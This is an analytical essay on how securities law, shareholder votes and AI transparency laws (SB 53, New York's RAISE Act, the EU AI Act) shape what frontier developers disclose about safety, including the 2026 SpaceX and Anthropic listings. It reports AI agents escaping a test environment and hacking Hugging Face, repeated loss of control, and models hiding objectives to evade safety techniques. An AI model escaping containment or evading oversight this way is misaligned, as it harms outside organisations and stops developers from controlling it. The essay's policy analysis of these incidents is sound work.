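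A listed company runs less risk of a shareholder lawsuit if it publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make biological weapons than if it calls the model safe and leaves out a bad test result. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b), which bans half-truths, to sue over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. The SEC can still act against a company for such an omission.

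Rule 10b-5 also protects investors in private companies such as OpenAI. The main difference is that thousands of investors in a listed company can sue together more easily. Normally, each investor would have to prove that they relied on the false statement. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance when shares trade in a well-developed market, because the price reflects public information and investors rely on the price. Shares in a private company have no such market price.

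Damages for a false statement can be very large, even if they cover only a small part of shareholders' losses. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), outside investors held shares worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, so a 1 percent fall would have cost them about $36 billion. Only those who bought while a false statement was inflating the price could claim damages.

Justice Byron White, who dissented from this part of the *Basic* decision, feared large judgments "payable in the last analysis by innocent investors". Damages come largely from the company or its insurers, so current shareholders end up compensating former ones. If White is right, these lawsuits may be a poor way to punish the managers who misled people.

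A 1995 law also shields companies from private lawsuits over most forecasts if they include meaningful cautionary statements. This gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, but little reason to say which ones are serious.

### When a fact is material

The modern test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had voted to sell the company to National Industries, which already owned 34 percent of it. One shareholder complained that the companies had left out facts about National's influence and the terms of the sale. The Court held that a missing fact counts as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder's vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

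A lower court had used a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this test, partly because frightened managers might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It accepted that rejecting the test would leave some true facts unreported.

This test is hard to apply to events that may never happen, such as most of the dangers in a system card. *Basic* dealt with this problem. Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger. It was in fact talking to Combustion Engineering, which agreed in December 1978 to buy it for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure.

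The Court disagreed and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude, weighed "in light of the totality of the company activity". An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be large enough, and the same event can be material to a small company but not to a large one.

The Court did not say how large the product of probability and magnitude must be. NYU Law's chapter *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other sum, and notes that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. A company deciding whether to disclose a worrying test result therefore has to guess what a jury would think years later.

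A company also cannot dismiss a bad result just because the sample was small. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* describes *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), in which Matrixx had not told investors about reports that its cold remedy had damaged people's sense of smell. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such reports can be material even if they are not statistically significant. The same reasoning should apply to a few alarming transcripts from a model.

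### The same risk at two companies

Suppose two companies discover the same flaw in their models. Each estimates a 10 percent chance that the flaw will cause a failure costing $20 billion in damages, refunds and lost customers, so the expected loss is $2 billion. One company is a diversified parent that earns $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising and software. The other sells only AI and earns $4 billion a year.

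| | Diversified parent | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $100 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected loss | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss as a share of annual profit | 2% | 50% |
| Cost of the failure, in years of profit | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chance of failure at which the expected loss reaches 5% of profit | 25% | 1% |

The last row uses an accounting rule of thumb that an amount below 5 percent of profit is probably not material. The parent's expected loss is well below that level, and the AI company's is ten times that level. The parent's expected loss would reach 5 percent of profit only if the chance of failure rose to one in four, while the AI company's would reach it at a chance of one in a hundred.

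The parent's lawyers could reasonably conclude that they do not have to mention the flaw. The AI company would have to describe the risk in its 10-K because a failure could ruin it. If it had already told investors that its model was reliable, omitting the flaw could also make that statement misleading. But it might not have to publish the test that revealed the flaw, since a clear description of the risk might satisfy the law.

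Some real companies earn more than the parent in this example. Microsoft (2026) reported a profit of $35.8 billion for the three months to June 2026, or about $2 billion every five days.

The example ignores what investors expect AI to earn in future. If they value Alphabet's shares mainly for the growth they expect from Gemini, a failure that damaged that growth could be material even if the direct loss was small. The example also treats 5 percent as a fixed threshold, but the SEC's staff treat it only as a starting point, because a smaller amount can matter if, for instance, it hides a breach of the law.

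Second, the example includes only what the company would pay. If the failure did $200 billion of harm to other people and courts made the company pay for a tenth of it, investors would count $20 billion. Materiality therefore leaves out most of the harm in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

If this reasoning is right, how much a company depends on AI affects what it must disclose about safety at least as much as whether it is listed. Anthropic is much closer to the AI company in the example. SpaceX is somewhere in between, because it also sells launches and satellite internet.

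### How Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft describe AI risk

Alphabet's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), filed on 5 February 2026, has about 14 pages of risk factors, including two paragraphs specifically about the dangers of developing and using AI. In the first, Alphabet lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, copyright, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity, the protection of minors and "other issues". In the second, it warns that it may not be able to find or fix every problem in advance, and that unintended consequences may affect human rights, privacy or employment.

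Other risk factors also mention AI, in connection with competition, data centre costs, cyberattacks and regulation. Alphabet cites the frontier AI laws of California and New York as examples of new rules. But neither the risk factors nor the description of the business includes any safety test results, risk thresholds, details of how Google trained a model, or specific incidents involving a model. Alphabet does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

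A few months before Alphabet filed its 10-K, Google published a framework report assessing severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro. In the 10-K, Alphabet calls Gemini 3 "our most intelligent AI model yet" and praises its reasoning and coding. Alphabet also states that the information on its websites is not part of the filing. Investors have to find the safety results outside the 10-K, and the executives who certify the filing do not certify them.

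Alphabet also says that it may not judge some security and privacy incidents to be material when they occur, and that a series of related incidents may turn out to be material together. This is a fair description of the materiality test. Under that test, a company may have no duty to tell investors about small AI safety failures, even though they can be the best warning of a large one.

Meta's and Microsoft's filings for 2024 are similar. In its risk factors, Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and said it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its technology. This was a real concern because Meta let anyone download Llama, but Meta did not describe any particular misuse there. Microsoft warned that its training methods might be flawed, that its data might be biased and that its AI might produce harmful content.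 Those warnings could apply to almost any AI developer. Both companies have since filed other annual reports, and Meta may have changed its wording after the release of Muse Spark.

### AI risk in other companies' annual reports

Annual reports are often vague about AI. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. Companies wrote an average of 2.7 different sentences about AI risk in 2024.

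Many of these companies do not seem to depend on AI. About 26 percent of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description, while 7 percent did the reverse. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from lawyers adding a standard warning, although a bank or a property company can have good reason to worry about AI-assisted fraud.

The researchers then read 444 sentences on AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. Ten were the largest American technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Another 20 were a random sample, and the last 20 had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without mentioning it in their business sections. Two researchers classified each sentence separately and then settled their disagreements.

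The large technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competition, 8 on risks to society and 2 on reputation. The risks to society were mostly misuse by outsiders, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and problems with privacy and security. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI models, or job losses or environmental harm caused by AI. The large technology companies tended to attribute risks to third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating them.

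By February 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all published safety frameworks that covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but they did not describe these dangers to investors as risks to the business. The materiality test may well allow this omission.

The sample of 50 is small, and the researchers did not systematically measure how much of the wording was boilerplate. The filings are also nearly two years old, though Alphabet's 10-K for 2025 suggests that at least one of the companies has not become much more specific since.

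### Shareholder proposals and founders' votes

SEC rules let shareholders who want more information propose a resolution for the annual meeting if they have held enough shares for long enough. Most such resolutions are only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes, though doing so would probably be embarrassing.

Investors have made several proposals about AI. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread misinformation, and the proposal received about 17 percent of the votes at each company. In December 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on how it obtains its AI training data. The board opposed the proposal, but it received about 36 percent of the votes. This proposal came closest to safety transparency, since training data is one of the subjects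 on which developers disclose least. None of the proposals asked for the results of dangerous capability tests.

The votes at Alphabet and Meta understate the support among ordinary investors because the founders have extra votes. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, its Class A shares one, and its Class C shares none. At the end of 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin owned 89.3 percent of the Class B shares, which amounted to about 6 percent of all Alphabet's shares but gave them 52.7 percent of the votes. Together they can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports.

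Meta has a similar arrangement, and Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its Class B shares. Class B made up about 14 percent of the company's shares and 61 percent of its votes, based on the share counts on the cover of Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025).

If the founders voted against the two misinformation proposals, as their boards recommended, overall support of 17 percent means that at least 35 percent of the other votes at Alphabet and more than 40 percent at Meta were in favour. The true figures are probably higher because some outside shareholders did not vote.

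Meta put ten shareholder proposals on the ballot for its 2026 annual meeting, none of which could pass without Zuckerberg's support (Meta, 2026). Microsoft, whose next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026, has no comparable controlling shareholder, so shareholder pressure is more likely to work there than at Alphabet or Meta. A proposal at Microsoft still needs support from the large investment funds, which mostly care about returns. A proposal can sometimes have an effect without passing, because a company may agree to publish something if the investor withdraws the proposal.

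### Reasons to expect more disclosure from listed companies

The best argument that listing makes companies more open is liability. In *Basic*, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that private lawsuits are an essential tool for enforcing securities law, which Congress based on a philosophy of full disclosure. Managers who could face a very large lawsuit have reason to be careful to tell the truth about what their models can do.

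These lawsuits have covered physical safety as well as finance. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them about its safety record, and later settled for $265 million. According to *Materialization of Risk in Securities Event-Driven Fraud Class Actions*, by the consultancy Analysis Group, the court in effect assumed that investors would have anticipated the disaster if Massey had disclosed its risks properly. Analysis Group objects that investors could not have known an explosion would happen, so damages based on the whole fall in the share price would usually be too high. Still, the case suggests that an AI company that boasts of its safety and then causes a disaster could face a similar lawsuit.

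Companies can also be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of people on Google+, its social network. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports, which said that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer could face a similar lawsuit if it warns that its models "may" deceive people when it knows they already have.

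Lawsuits like this do not necessarily lead to detailed disclosure. In its latest 10-K, Alphabet writes that it has discovered software errors in the past and "may in the future discover" others. That is more honest than a purely hypothetical warning, but Alphabet does not say which errors it found or how serious they were.

Financial analysts could also get more information from listed companies. The economists Paul Healy and Krishna Palepu described analysts in a 2001 review as intermediaries who help uncover what managers know and investors do not. Analysts can question executives every quarter, and an SEC rule prohibits a listed company from giving them material information that it withholds from the public. That rule does not cover a private company such as OpenAI. But analysts have limited time and will mostly ask about revenue and spending on data centres unless they think a safety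 problem could affect profits.

Auditors probably make less difference. They check a company's accounts and, at large listed companies, its controls over financial reporting. They do not audit system cards or repeat safety tests, such as a test of whether Gemini can help someone make a weapon.

Whistleblower rules may matter more than disclosure rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Some protections also cover private companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators, although OpenAI was not listed. Listing would add protection, but an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous would still have to connect the danger to a misleading statement or another breach of the law.

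### Reasons to expect less

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting the technical limits or controversial effects of their AI. The *Macquarie* decision gives companies more reason to stay silent, because it makes silence fairly safe legally.

Publishing bad news early can also protect a company. Investors who buy shares after reading about a flaw can hardly claim that the company hid it from them. Publishing only the good results is the riskiest course. Google and Meta have both published some unflattering results.

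Companies may also stay silent to protect their share price. Altman's argument for delaying OpenAI's listing is a version of this. Executives at listed companies face this pressure every trading day because they hold a lot of stock, and its price can fall within minutes of a bad announcement. At private companies, the pressure is probably strongest during funding rounds, when an alarming report could reduce what investors would pay.

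Even if liability leads companies to write more, they may write more boilerplate. In *TSC*, Justice Thurgood Marshall worried that fear of liability would produce trivial disclosures, and half a century later Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found much vague language. They also note that earlier research found companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance, but that scholars disagree about whether the quality improved. In 2023 the SEC followed this guidance with specific rules on how companies must describe their management of cyber risk.

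Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI, particularly for AI developers. Such rules could make materiality less important by, for example, requiring every listed developer to state whether a model had reached one of its risk thresholds. Listing would then matter much more for safety transparency. But the rules would not apply to OpenAI until it listed, and a developer that disliked them would have another reason to stay private.

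## Transparency laws that apply whether or not a company is listed

Since 2025 frontier developers have faced a second set of disclosure rules, which concern safety directly. The European Union and California have laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply to listed and privately held companies alike, based on the computing power they use, the revenue they earn or where they offer their models.

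The laws set a minimum for every large developer, but much of the information they require goes only to officials.

### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

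All six companies easily pass the revenue test. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control, so xAI's revenue can be combined with SpaceX's. That was probably true before SpaceX bought xAI, because Musk controlled both. If so, neither the purchase nor the listing changed xAI's position under SB 53.

Outsiders cannot easily check the computing test, because developers keep secret how much computing they use and SB 53 does not make them publish it. A rough estimate is possible for two older models. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the 7.38 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 4 come to about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Microsoft's 15,000 chips would have had to train MAI-1-preview for more than six months to exceed it. The companies' 2026 flagship models are probably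 well above the threshold, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The California Legislature specified that property damage does not include a fall in the value of shares, which is usually the whole injury in a securities lawsuit.

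### What a developer must publish, and when

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

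A large frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A system card with this information is enough. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

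These rules deal well with the timing of reports. A large developer would now break the law if it published a frontier model's card six weeks after the model's release, as xAI did with Grok 4. The rules are weaker on content, since a company can summarise its test results in a few sentences and need not name its outside testers or disclose anything about training data.

Companies may also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

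### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These assessments cover the models that outsiders know least about, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt too. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on these incidents. It will contain only combined figures and no company names, so readers will not be able to use it to compare the six companies.

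The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

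The limits of this list became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents. State officials concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

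OpenAI disclosed the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures, either from Meta, which was listed, or from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Its proposal would cover a model that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, and would have covered the Hugging Face attack. This is a real change of position, although the attack had already embarrassed OpenAI and the rule would also apply to its competitors.

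### Penalties, lawsuits and whistleblowers

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Microsoft earned $1 million in less than four minutes, on average, in the quarter to June 2026, so for a company that size the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

Breaches can also be hard to find. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system of recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*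 (2026). These auditors could eventually help find breaches.

California's biggest case against a frontier developer relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and that it broke its own internal policies. SB 53 also penalises companies for making false statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking their own frameworks, but only with fines. Under the older laws, Bonta can also ask the court to make OpenAI change its practices.

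OpenAI had publicly disclosed 19 cases by mid-October, but according to the complaint, it told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI also sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' activity. These figures measure different things, and one case may involve many notices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, which OpenAI may dispute in court.

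SB 53 protects whistleblowers at both listed and private companies. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger does not have to connect it to investor fraud to be protected. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

The special whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a problem in another team's model, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

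The employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety employees in 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reported that one of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies.

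### Attempts to override state law

A federal law can override SB 53, and several people in Washington have tried to pass one that would. Congress rejected an early ban on state AI regulation, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a later attempt through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

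A Senate draft in September went further. It would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a law might make models safer but leave the public with less information if it overrode California's publication rules without replacing them.

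None of these proposals had displaced SB 53 by 10 November 2026. On that date, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others (2026), described California as still deciding how to implement the law, including how detailed frameworks should be. The report also called for the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined interested parties: one writer the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI.

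### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then revised it to resemble SB 53. The act also applies to developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

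The act is not yet in force, so it could have affected what the six companies published in 2026 only if they were preparing for it early. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its requirements for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models, such as Llama 4, comply.

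The most useful duty for the public, which SB 53 leaves out, requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data using an official template. The template asks for the main public datasets, whether the company used its own users' data, and a list of the websites that supplied the most material. Google's summary for Gemma 4 follows this format. A publisher could learn more from such a list than from the general descriptions in most system cards, although the summary does not list individual works.

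Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By the estimate above, Llama 4 was close to the Act's threshold.

Independent experts delivered the Code of Practice to the European Commission in July 2025. It sets out one way to comply with the Act, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. That summer Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Two of the three listed companies and two of the three private ones signed everything, so listing does not explain the difference. Meta and xAI must still obey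 the Act, but have to show in some other way that they meet the obligations covered by the chapters they did not sign.

Companies that sign the code send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also report incidents to officials, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

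The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, the maximum would be $12 billion, 12,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The power is four months old, so it is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use it.

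### Access for the US government

An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials can test the models themselves during this time, which may be more useful than reading a company's report. The framework does not require developers to publish anything. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (November 2026).

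The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. Customers could not see what officials had found in the withdrawn models.

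On 30 September, OpenAI and other developers made the White House a separate, nonbinding pledge that includes independent auditing. Duball relays a report that Zuckerberg played a prominent part in shaping it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | What the public gets | What only officials get | Position on 5 December 2026 |
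|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Computing power; revenue for most duties | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Computing power and revenue | Safety framework | Incident reports | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Offering a model in the EU; computing power for extra duties | Summary of training data; some safety summaries | Full model reports, technical documents and incident reports | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
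| Federal framework of June 2026 (US) | Taking part, with some government pressure | Nothing required | Access to models before release | Operating, with details withheld |

### Have the companies complied, and has the gap narrowed?

No regulator has published a company-by-company assessment, so the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own publications. OpenAI and Anthropic released their main 2026 system cards on the same day as the models. Meta did the same with its framework and its report on Muse Spark. These three companies seem to comply with SB 53 on timing.

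Google's position is less certain. It published its report on Gemini 4 Argon up to 13 days after vetted cybersecurity specialists got access. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once an outside party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google therefore had no duty to publish yet if the specialists were mainly testing Argon, but the report may have been late if they were using it to defend their own systems.

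It is unclear whether Meta's and xAI's frameworks contain what SB 53 requires. The AI Safety Index panel found that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds and that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to releases. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to both the thresholds and their connection to releases. A general description might satisfy the law without satisfying the panel, so these findings do not prove a violation. Microsoft's compliance is hard to assess because MAI-1-preview came out before the law took effect and was probably below the law's threshold.

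xAI has also gone to court over a California law on training data, AB 2013. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI offered to Californians, whatever the developer's size. xAI's lawsuit called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act as well, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, noted. xAI was not yet part of a listed company when it filed either case. Other developers keep much the same information secret, but usually without suing.

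The laws have probably reduced the differences in whether and when companies publish safety reports, since a large developer can no longer legally release a frontier model in California without one. There is little sign that they have reduced the differences in how much the reports contain. The gap between Anthropic's and xAI's grades in the AI Safety Index widened during the first months of SB 53. Those grades also depend on conduct, and the Stanford index has not scored any model released since the law took effect, so a proper comparison is not yet possible. But a large gap in content is to be expected, because the law accepts summaries. Anthropic's 319-page card goes far beyond the minimum, and a less willing company could probably comply in a few pages.

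## What changed when xAI and Anthropic became listed

The two listings of 2026 gave the public new information, mostly about what AI failures could cost the companies. SpaceX disclosed that it expected to lose lawsuits, some of them over Grok, and Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met one of its own risk thresholds. Neither company backed its disclosures with test results that outsiders could check. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI, which stayed private, made a similar one in an ordinary system card.

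### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX filed its public S-1 on 20 May 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Reuters had reported some of its contents a month earlier, in a story The Star published as *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX warned that regulators were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images of others without their consent, and of children. It said it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, "which has occurred in the past". By disclosing that it had already lost access, SpaceX avoided the kind of hypothetical warning that led to the Google+ lawsuit against Alphabet.

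SpaceX also named two Grok features as risks to the business. "Spicy" mode generates sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" mode gives the voice assistant a combative personality. Gizmodo quoted SpaceX's warning that these features could produce misinformation and exploitative images and lead to lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers. According to PC Gamer, SpaceX also disclosed proposed class actions and investigations by regulators and police in the United States and abroad.

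The most useful new fact was probably the size of SpaceX's reserve for litigation losses. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) puts it at more than $500 million. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* puts it at about $530 million and ties only part of it to complaints about Grok's images. Under accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a lawsuit when it thinks a loss is probable and can estimate the amount, so the reserve shows that SpaceX expected to pay. As a private company, xAI would not have had to tell the public this. Without a breakdown, though, outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for Grok.

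News outlets had already reported most of the facts behind these warnings. A reader of the warnings would still not know how xAI trained Grok or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Some investors thought SpaceX had left too much out of its S-1. SOC Investment Group wrote a letter about the departure of xAI staff and a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The S-1 did not mention the post, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group's concern was financial, as it wanted to know whether SpaceX had considered reducing the value of xAI in its accounts. But staff departures also matter for safety, since the AI Safety Index panel had found no sign of a substantial safety team at xAI.

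Since June, SpaceX has had to update investors every three months, most recently in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September. Investors who want more information have little leverage, because Musk controls most of the votes.

### xAI's safety documents after 12 June

It is still an open question whether xAI's safety documents improved after the 12 June listing. Comparing its model cards and safety framework from before and after that date would provide better evidence than anything SpaceX told investors. The two main ratings don't yet allow this comparison because their latest editions cover only the period before the listing.

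Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the listing, because California's SB 53 and the EU's power to fine AI developers both took effect in 2026. A longer model card in the autumn could easily be a response to either.

A little evidence from before the listing does not support the idea that preparing to list makes a company more open in general. In the same spring that lawyers for SpaceX, xAI's parent, were describing Grok's legal problems as part of the compulsory risk disclosures in the S-1, xAI failed for the first time to return the voluntary AI Safety Index survey. One missing survey could have a mundane explanation, such as the loss of the employee who used to fill it in.

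### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission in a short notice. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages about risk in Anthropic's 335-page S-1. SpaceX's filing had 38 in more than 250 pages. Anthropic's risk factors took up about 69,800 of the document's 240,000 words. Much of the document is repetition, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The risks it covered were also unusual. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Alphabet's latest 10-K does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

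Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, describes several warnings that come close to the subjects of a system card:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If the model were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models.
- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".
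- No single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

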